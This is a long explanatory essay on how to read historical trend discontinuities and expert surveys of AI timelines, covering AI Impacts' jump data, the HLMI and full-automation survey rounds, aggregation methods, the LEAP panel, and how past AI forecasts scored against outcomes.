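Missing records can make gradual progress look like a sudden jump. In AI Impacts' data, two little-known eighteenth-century cotton gins appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their trend, probably because nobody recorded the machines before them. Columbus's second Atlantic crossing counts as a jump of 1,465 years over his first, which AI Impacts attributes to luck, experience and now having a known destination. Neither case is robust, but both add to the totals for large jumps.

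The list of ten events is more reliable, although it depends on Grace's judgment of what counts as a clear departure. She expects many small errors in the data but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three events.

A bigger difficulty is that the size of a jump depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The Great Eastern, which Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long series for all ships, so it compared the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's largest warships. On an exponential trend, the ship was about 400 years early. But the warships' growth rate had been increasing, so their sizes followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. On that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early. *Historic trends in ship size*, by AI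 Impacts, reports that the seventeen jumps in the two warship series disappear when the trend is treated as hyperbolic.

The hyperbola is not obviously the better forecast. It implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, so no ship of the 1850s could have been much more than a decade ahead of that trend. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an independent study, finds a jump of about 40 years, because no ship exceeded the Great Eastern's length until 1899. This figure measures the ship's lead over later ships, which a forecaster in 1858 could not have known.

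Sempere also examined the time needed to travel around the world. When aircraft took the record in 1931, the jump equalled 11 years of progress if progress is measured in days saved, and 40 years if it is measured in percentage saved. For Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961, the figures are 1 year and 27 years. The percentage measure is more sensible here, because a steady trend in days saved would eventually forecast negative travel times, and Sempere finds that a near-exponential curve fits the past records more naturally than a straight line.

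Two more of the ten large, robust events depend on a similar choice, between a straight line and an exponential curve. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, describes the George Washington Bridge as more than a century ahead of a record that had grown by 3.8 metres a year since 1826. On an exponential curve through the same earlier records, it was about 54 years ahead. An exponential curve also reduces the 1987 superconductor's lead from 140 years to about 34, and neither event would then count as large. AI Impacts uses straight lines because it treats a series as linear unless it curves upwards.

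In a reply to Sempere's essay on the prior, a reader questions whether smoothness on a chart is the right test and proposes asking whether the effects were sudden for other groups and their decisions. The reader's example is large ships, whose growth may have been gradual in European shipyards but was hardly gradual for the Aztecs. This is a good objection for planners, because an unbroken trend in someone else's industry can still come as a shock. However, the objection does not help estimate how often a forecast of the trend itself will fail.

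### Where jumps occur, and who could have seen them coming

Jumps were most common in what AI Impacts calls product features, such as the size of ships or the height of buildings, which are rarely the main purpose of the product. The 16 trends of this kind had 4.6 jumps each on average, while the other 22 had 0.7. The three metrics closest to overall value, such as the price of books, had none, but they were also the hardest to measure, so jumps could have gone unnoticed.

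One explanation is that when many people are trying to improve a metric, they take each small gain as soon as it becomes possible. A neglected metric can fall far behind what is technically feasible, then jump when somebody has a reason to improve it. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile. But it was inaccurate and carried a small payload, and Germany built it mainly to frighten Parisians. A reply to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* similarly argues that building heights hardly followed the underlying technology.

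Records for crossing the Atlantic allow a rough comparison. Between 1841 and 1909, shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner, and the record made only one jump, equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. From 1938 to 1974, when crossing speed was less of a goal in itself, aircraft produced four jumps of 19 to 25 years. AI Impacts considers this weak support for the idea that jumps are rarer when people are trying to improve what is being measured, and aircraft technology may have changed faster anyway. Nuclear weapons are a counterexample, since they produced a jump even though the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars to develop them.

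The lack of jumps in the few broad measures of value is mildly reassuring for a plan that depends on cost. But if a plan depends on a technology becoming usable for a new task, the technology's usefulness can still jump when it crosses a threshold, even if every component improves steadily.

AI Impacts did not count how many of the ten large, robust events people could have foreseen. Its case descriptions suggest that perhaps six gave outsiders some years of warning. Trends in aircraft and rockets pointed to the flight and the missile. The Great Eastern and the George Washington Bridge took years to build in public. Telegraphs already worked on land, and engineers made several attempts to lay a cable across the Atlantic. The Paris Gun and the atomic bomb were military secrets, and the superconductor contradicted the accepted theory. There is too little evidence to judge the Pyramid of Djoser.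 This tally relies on hindsight and leaves out equally promising projects that failed.

A jump in a record may also come before the technology is very useful. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) reports that the first version of a new technology almost always has very low practical value, but that the technology then improves quickly. The transatlantic cable of 1858 took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, which made it slower than a ship for messages of more than about 1,400 words, and it failed after about a month. A planner could have used the cable as a signpost, but the next working one came eight years later, and the delay was mostly due to a lack of support.

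Warnings of this kind may still come too late for long commitments. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* recounts that American air force leaders in the 1940s saw the missile's potential but expected bombers to remain dominant for another ten years. The first successful ICBM test came in 1957, so their timing was reasonable. But American weapons programmes now take eleven years on average, and at that pace a bomber ordered because of the forecast would have entered service at about the same time as the missiles.

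## Surveys of AI timelines and how their answers are combined

Planners who want a date for human-level AI mostly use surveys, because no historical series can provide one. The largest is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run four times since 2016 among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its best-known result is the year by which machines have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task. That year depends heavily on how the organisers word the question and combine the answers. It also leaves out most of what the respondents said about the next ten years, the period that matters for commitments made now.

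### From one answer to a date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds. It defines *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half are given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach each one. The other half are given periods of 10, 20 and 40 years and estimate the chance of HLMI within each.

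In October 2023, the median answers to the three fixed-probability questions were 5, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues turn a respondent's three answers into a full curve by fitting a *gamma distribution*, a family of curves with at most one peak and two adjustable parameters. They choose the parameters that minimise the squared differences between the curve and the stated probabilities. A respondent who gave the median answers would be easy to fit, since a gamma curve can pass within one percentage point of all three. The curve also gives probabilities for other years, such as about a 24% chance within ten years.

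"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" averages respondents' probability curves year by year, a method called linear pooling. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the average of 1,714 curves reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Because 2047 comes from averaging probabilities, it isn't the median of the dates that individual researchers named.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found faults in how curves were fitted to them. A curve with two parameters can match two of a respondent's answers exactly, but not always all three. When the fit is poor, the original method tends to match two answers and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% answer. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

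The fit can be even worse for someone who thinks a sudden break is possible. Suppose a respondent thinks that current methods might reach HLMI very soon, but that if they fail it will take most of a century, and so answers 5, 80 and 120 years. The best gamma curve by the original criterion runs through the two later points. It gives HLMI less than a one-in-a-million chance of arriving within five years, although the respondent said one in ten. Adamczewski's more flexible curves, which pass through all three points, hardly changed the combined result, so distortions this large must have been rare or have offset each other.

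The wording of the question has a much larger effect. The combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years among respondents given fixed probabilities, compared with 34 years among those given fixed periods. AI Impacts assigned the two versions at random, so the groups should have held the same opinions on average. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

The same thing happens with narrower questions. Adamczewski found that, for the job of retail salesperson, the median respondent given fixed years put the chance of full automation by 2043 at 50%. About 85% of respondents given fixed probabilities named that year or an earlier one for a 50% chance. People may take the numbers in a question as a hint about what is reasonable. Respondents asked when the chance will reach 10% must name a year, while those asked for the chance within ten years can write zero. A planner who wants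 to know the chance by the year a plant opens has a question that resembles the fixed-years version, but that doesn't make the fixed-years answers more accurate.

### Every task and every occupation

A separate group of 774 respondents were asked about the *full automation of labor* (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after the 50% date for HLMI.

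The later dates for FAOL make little sense if both groups had the same thing in mind. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. And before they reached the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first may well have led them to give later dates.

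Both survey questions include the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption". This contradicts the simpler explanation in the RAND study by Sarma and colleagues, that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, but a planner can't treat 2047 as the date of the technology and 2116 as the date of its use.

Grace and colleagues also obtained a third date by having respondents extrapolate a trend without knowing it. Respondents estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own field had covered since they started working in it. If someone has seen a third of the distance covered in ten years, the remaining two thirds will take another twenty at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct HLMI question and far below the 93 years for FAOL. The calculation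 assumes constant speed, but 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and only 17% said the first half. Allowing for this acceleration would have given an earlier date.

### What the median removes

Adamczewski recommends combining the HLMI and FAOL answers, arguing that two headline dates let readers pick the one they like. He found that the HLMI date had been reported far more widely than the FAOL date. He also replaced the mean of the curves with the median. The table compares his result with his recalculation using the original method, which puts the middle FAOL date at 2110 instead of the published 2116.

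| Question and rule | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

For a planner whose factory opens in 2031, the first row gives a 20% chance of HLMI by the opening date, while in the last row the chance doesn't reach 20% until 2048. Part of the difference comes from merging the questions and part from using the median. The year 2843 in the middle row results from using the mean, which a minority who consider full automation almost impossible can keep below 80% for centuries.

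Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median improves on the mean as "very low" and calls the mean a reasonable choice. He picked the median because it gives the same curve whether one takes it over probabilities or over years. Other rules failed on these data. Averaging the years fails because a few people gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. The geometric mean of odds fails because many fitted curves are practically at 0 or 1 in any given year, and one such curve moves the whole average to 0 or 1. Limiting every probability to between 10% and 90% avoids this and gives roughly the same result as the ordinary mean, but Adamczewski considers that limit extreme, given that the survey itself asked for 10% and 90% dates.

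The raw answers from the fixed-years group show the effect of the median without any curve-fitting.

| Event | Mean answer | Median answer | Highest 15% of respondents said at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 18.3% | 10% | 50% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 34.7% | 30% | 75% |
| FAOL within 10 years | 6.0% | 0% | 10% |
| FAOL within 20 years | 12.3% | 2% | 30% |

At least half of the respondents gave full automation within ten years no chance, so the mean of 6% comes entirely from the others. For a $10 billion plant that full automation would make worthless, a 6% risk is an expected loss of $600 million, but a planner who used only the median would put the expected loss at zero. The survey data can't show whether the respondents behind the 6% were well informed or just filled in the form quickly. But about one respondent in seven gave HLMI at least an even chance within ten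 years, which is too many to dismiss as slips, and some of them work on the technology.

Both rules become misleading for more distant years. Adamczewski plotted the FAOL probabilities for single years and found two clusters for 2080 and for 2100, one near zero and one near certainty. The average for those years is close to the middle of the scale, but few respondents think the probability is near 50%. The median is also unreliable because it can jump from one cluster to the other. HLMI answers also vary widely, but without two strong peaks.

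Adamczewski therefore wants any summary to include the disagreement among experts. Under the merged question, a quarter of the experts gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and a quarter gave it more than 60%. This spread is more useful to a planner than "2073" because the planner can then ask what the experts above 60% believe and whether they are right.

### Four rounds, and a long wait for the fourth

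The latest round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the main dates.

| Round | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance by | FAOL, 50% chance by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
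| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed over six years, then moved 18 years earlier in about two and a half years. Question wording can't explain the shift, because the questions in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds were nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The 2023 round drew on six publication venues, up from two in the previous round, but respondents from the old and new venues held similar opinions. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, and its success is the obvious candidate explanation.

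Forecasts for specific achievements changed much less. Of the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from folding laundry to winning a mathematics competition, 21 moved earlier and 11 later. The average shift was one year earlier, which is odd if these tasks are intermediate steps toward an end goal whose forecast moved 13 years earlier. Compared with 2016, 15 of 18 tasks had moved later.

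The shape of the curve explains part of this. In the 2023 forecast, the probability of HLMI rises from 50% in 2047 to 80% in 2110, or about half a percentage point per year. Because the curve is so flat, a small change in probability moves the 50% date by many years. The 2022 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060, and the 2023 respondents gave it perhaps 60% by that year, judging by the neighbouring points. That ten-point increase is a real change of opinion, but it sounds smaller than the 13-year shift in the 50% date. The 10% date moved only from 2029 to 2027. Planners who follow these surveys would do better to track the probability for the year their own project opens.

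A larger sample doesn't make the date more reliable. The confidence band around the 2023 curve is narrower than the 2022 band, but Grace and colleagues point out that this only reflects better knowledge of what the average respondent thinks, and that respondents' views had not moved closer together.

In 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers, and about 10% replied. According to Portfolio, researchers at AI Impacts suspect that the sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues that supply the addresses. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading laboratories. The laboratory researchers see unpublished systems but also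 have a stake in believing that their work will change the world, so having too few of them could bias the survey in either direction. In each of the survey's first three rounds, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had taken it in North America.

The 2024 results took about 21 months to appear. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still described them as "coming soon". When Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2026, the latest large survey they could cite was from October 2023. They quoted its estimate of 2047 beside prediction markets and models based on computing power, whose central estimates lay in the 2030s. Anyone who planned from the survey figure was using opinions more than two years old, and more than a year older than the 2024 responses that had already been collected.

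The situation had changed again by the time the survey's results came out. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR report from November 2026, which concluded that AI development at Anthropic was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check this. The same article quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent forecaster of rapid progress, who now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. He belongs to a small and unusually worried circle, and the survey's respondents might not have come to agree with him, but nobody knows what they would say today.

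One way to correct for the delay is to extrapolate the change between survey rounds. Between the last two rounds, the HLMI date came five years closer in fourteen months. At that rate, a survey in 2028 would give 2028 as the HLMI date. But revisions of good forecasts should be unpredictable, because a forecaster who knows which way the next revision will go should make it now. The HLMI date has moved earlier three times in a row, which might mean that researchers keep adjusting too slowly or that the news kept surprising them. Three movements are too few to tell which. The direction can also change, as it did when the FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then moved earlier.

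The revisions show how unstable these dates are over a normal lead time. A company that ordered a power plant in mid-2022 and consulted the survey would have seen a date of 2060 for HLMI. By the end of 2024, with years of construction still to go, the date was 2042. The 2022 round's confidence band gave no sign of an 18-year revision. A realistic error range for the survey date has to include revisions of that size.

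### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month it surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and separately surveys superforecasters and members of the public. Because many of the same people answer repeatedly, a change between two waves is more likely to mean that people changed their minds than that the sample changed. The results appear within weeks.

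The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates are subject to conditions that a planner could easily miss.

Panellists answered in two steps. They first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panellists will agree that AGI exists. The median was 80% in both groups. They then gave the date on the assumption that this happens. The experts' conditional forecast has a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To get ordinary probabilities, one has to multiply by 0.8:

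| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance passes 50% around 2057, so someone who reads "2050" as the even-odds date is about seven years too early. (The calculation is approximate, since multiplying two medians does not give exactly the median of the products.)

The definition requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. But the system may cost up to five times as much as human labour, and it doesn't have to do physical work. A footnote in the same summary gives a different standard, which is beating the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

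By either definition, AGI should arrive before HLMI, which requires machines to do all tasks, including physical ones, at a lower cost than people. But the surveys put AGI at around 2057 and HLMI at around 2042. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress than people who build AI systems. LEAP also asks when a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives. And its summary gives the median expert's forecast, whereas AI Impacts averages whole curves, which lets a minority with very early dates pull the result forward. Because the two dates are constructed so differently, a planner can't average them or use one to check the other.

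The years 2039 and 2065 describe the uncertainty within the median forecast and don't measure how much the experts disagree. The three published years might be the same even if a sizeable group on the panel expected AGI by 2030.

The panel's opinions on the broader impact of AI have moved slowly. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Over nine months, the mean rating of the experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and that of the superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. Some participants changed their ratings more, with 15% raising theirs by more than one point and 11% lowering theirs by more than one. In the later wave, experts on average gave an 11% chance to the top level, which Silver reserves for events on the scale of the rise of humans.

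### Whether anyone asks about sudden change

A probability curve for a milestone shows when people expect it, but not how they expect progress to get there. Suppose two experts both give HLMI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2060. One expects steady improvement but is unsure how far there is to go. The other expects a long stagnation that a single discovery will end, but does not know when the discovery will come. The builder of a power plant needs to know how much electricity data centres will use in 2035, and the two experts would forecast very different amounts.

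The Expert Survey on Progress in AI includes questions about a break, but only one that comes after HLMI. Respondents read an argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years (an *intelligence explosion*). In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought the argument had an "even chance" (41–60%) of being broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. They gave a 10% chance that there would be AI vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty.

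Respondents were again widely split around the median. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, reports the full distribution of answers on the feedback argument. About 29% of respondents called the argument likely or quite likely to be right, 21% gave it about even odds, and 50% called it unlikely or quite unlikely. Twelve percent gave it more than an 80% chance, and 26% gave it 20% or less.

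A planner can combine these answers with the HLMI curve. In the 2023 round, the chance of HLMI by 2031 was 20%, as was the chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years after HLMI. Multiplying the two gives 4% by 2033. The true implied figure is probably higher, because people who expect HLMI early may also expect it to have explosive effects. The calculation also assumes that the acceleration can't start until machines outperform people at everything. The feedback loop only requires AI systems to do most of the research, so it could begin well before they can do physical tasks such as folding laundry and installing wiring. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They agreed that AI agents would gradually turn from assistants into autonomous developers, but disagreed about what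 would happen after that.

A more direct way to ask about breaks is to ask whether the goal requires one. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews did this in an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers. About 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 19% said that current methods are enough. Yet 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. Because 52% and 66% add up to 118%, at least 18% of the sample must have given both answers. These researchers think that the breakthrough will come soon or has already happened. The sample is too small to give the percentages much weight, but it suggests that planners should not assume a technology is far away because it needs a breakthrough.

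Slowdowns get even less attention. Respondents answer the HLMI question on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A war that destroyed chip factories would count as such a disruption, and so perhaps would a strict international ban. This assumption makes the answers easier to compare, but it excludes some of the most likely causes of a sudden slowdown, so the resulting curve is too early as an unconditional forecast. If a planner thinks there is a 20% chance of a disruption large enough to delay HLMI beyond 2042, the survey's 50% for that year falls to 40%. Respondents could still allow for progress that stalls for technical or commercial reasons, but readers can't tell from a late date whether they expected a stall or steady progress that would take a long time.

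The institute behind LEAP came closest to asking about the pace of AI progress. In the panel's first wave, it described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI remains a useful assistant but doesn't transform much. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the announcement of the results, reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, leaving 49% for moderate progress.

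A reader commenting under the announcement disputed this summary and saw "a very realistic chance" that the result had been "quite significantly misreported". The exact wording matters because LEAP often settles hard-to-define questions, such as those about AGI, by what its own panel will say in the future. A percentage can then mean either the probability of a scenario or the share of panellists who will eventually choose it. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderately fast, and so gives the rapid scenario no chance, might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. If the responses were forecasts of such shares, a planner can't derive the probability of rapid progress from them or use 23% as that probability in a cost calculation.

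Scenario questions are still the most useful for planning, provided that the probabilities are clear and the experts also forecast the quantity the planner needs to know within each scenario. Suppose a utility's advisers expect data centres to need 1.5 times today's power in a slow scenario, 3 times in a moderate one and 8 times in a rapid one, with probabilities of 28%, 49% and 23%. The median forecast is 3 times today's power, and it would stay the same if the advisers raised the rapid figure from 8 to 20. A utility that built for the median would have twice the capacity it needed in the slow scenario and less than half of what it needed in the rapid one.

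## Forecasts of AI progress scored against results

Many forecasts of AI results a few years ahead can now be scored, though forecasts for 2047 cannot. Most forecasters expected AI systems to improve more slowly than they did, at least on standard tests. Some company leaders and scenario writers expected faster progress than occurred.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The tournament ended about a month before ChatGPT came out. Of its 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later occurred. Three of these results are scores on *benchmarks*, standard sets of test problems.

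| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One surprise of this size would prove little, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But the results were not independent, because better language models contributed to all of them. At most, the chance of all four would be the lowest figure in each column, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters did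 badly even on this generous reading, while the experts may just have been unlucky.

The olympiad question slightly exaggerates the pattern. Participants forecast the year an AI would first win a gold medal, so the question could resolve by 2025 only because the medal came early. If no system had won gold, the question would still be open, and forecasters who had expected gold by 2024 would not have been scored as wrong.

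Forecasters in the same tournament greatly overestimated progress in two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million (32 times as much) and the median expert 0.60 million (60 times as much). Forecasters underestimated wind, solar and batteries, but they don't underestimate new technology in general.

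In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, so the AI experts' better forecasts may partly reflect optimism about their own subject. An earlier contest offers some evidence that AI experts also learn faster. For that contest, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated the scores at first. By the second year, the AI experts had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

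Other checks suggest that the underestimation is specific to benchmarks. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, an American funder, found that participants in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared researchers' forecasts for 32 milestones, taken from AI Impacts' 2016 survey, with what had happened about six years later, and judged them "just right" overall.

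### Why the simple rules did so well

Across all resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the 2022 tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individuals, which supports the theory that averaging cancels private errors. If individual scores follow a bell curve, the median was more accurate than roughly 84% of participants. However, there was only weak evidence that the median did better than a rule that always predicts no change, and it did not beat a rule that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule.

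This is partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Suppose there are twenty such events, each with a true chance of 5%. A forecaster who gives each one 5% is perfectly calibrated, while the no-change rule gives each one zero. There is a 36% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the rule scores better on every question. There is a 38% chance that exactly one happens, in which case the forecaster scores better overall, but only slightly, with a total squared error of 0.95 against 1. Telling the two apart would take far more questions than the tournament had.

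Other questions concerned quantities that change slowly. Extending the past trend predicts their next value closely, which leaves human judgment little room to improve on it. The AI benchmarks changed quickly, and a no-change forecast would have missed badly on them. A simple rule can rank highly on an overall score that mixes both kinds of question even if it misses every sudden change, so that score can't show whether trend extrapolation would have beaten the panel on the AI questions alone.

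Discussion also did not reliably bring forecasts closer together. One tournament question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates fell by 42% during the tournament, while the experts' roughly tripled. It also notes that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects. A planner who trusted the superforecasters because they increasingly agreed would have relied on the group that gave lower probabilities to the AI results in the table.

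### One year ahead

Forecasters did much better in a survey about 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with AI Digest, which organised the survey, and the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of rapid progress. The 421 respondents forecast the year-end values of several measures.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
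| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

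Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, and the average across the five benchmarks was about 81%. The ranges were very well calibrated, much better than retrospective studies usually find for experts on other technologies.

The respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. People who expect fast progress tend to score well when progress is fast, so these respondents would probably have done worse if it had slowed.

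The near-perfect median for FrontierMath was partly luck, because it pooled two groups whose errors offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among respondents who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards.

The grading was also less exact than the table suggests. The RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and other models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July, halfway through the forecast period. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI suspects that some respondents ignored the existing trend and that others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores in a field as sensitive as hacking. If so, part of the error came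 from misjudging what companies would disclose rather than what their models could do.

Respondents did worst on revenue, where only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the outcome. The organisers had given them an outdated starting figure, which used a number for OpenAI from August 2024. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to multiply by 3.4, which from the correct starting point would have given about $22 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion. Many respondents had assumed that growth of two to three times a year would continue, but revenue grew 4.8 times. For planners this is the most worrying result, because unusually optimistic people extended a steep trend and still underestimated a quantity that directly affects demand for chips and power.

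### A running panel, and a comparison of groups

AI progress has overtaken some of the LEAP panel's shorter-term forecasts very quickly. In the panel's fourth survey wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panellists forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed.

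The test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them and the forecast of 14% means about two. A reader commented that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, but not all the same one, for a total of three between them. GPT-5.2 added two to that total. The forecast was clearly too low, but each problem is worth nearly seven points, so the size of the error shouldn't be given much weight.

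Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups over the previous eighteen months. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who also belongs to the LEAP panel, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He puts the LiveCodeBench Pro score at 53% by the end of 2025, which differs from the institute's 33%, perhaps because the problem set changes over time. Some of his other comparisons are:

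| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most panellists) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue rate, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |

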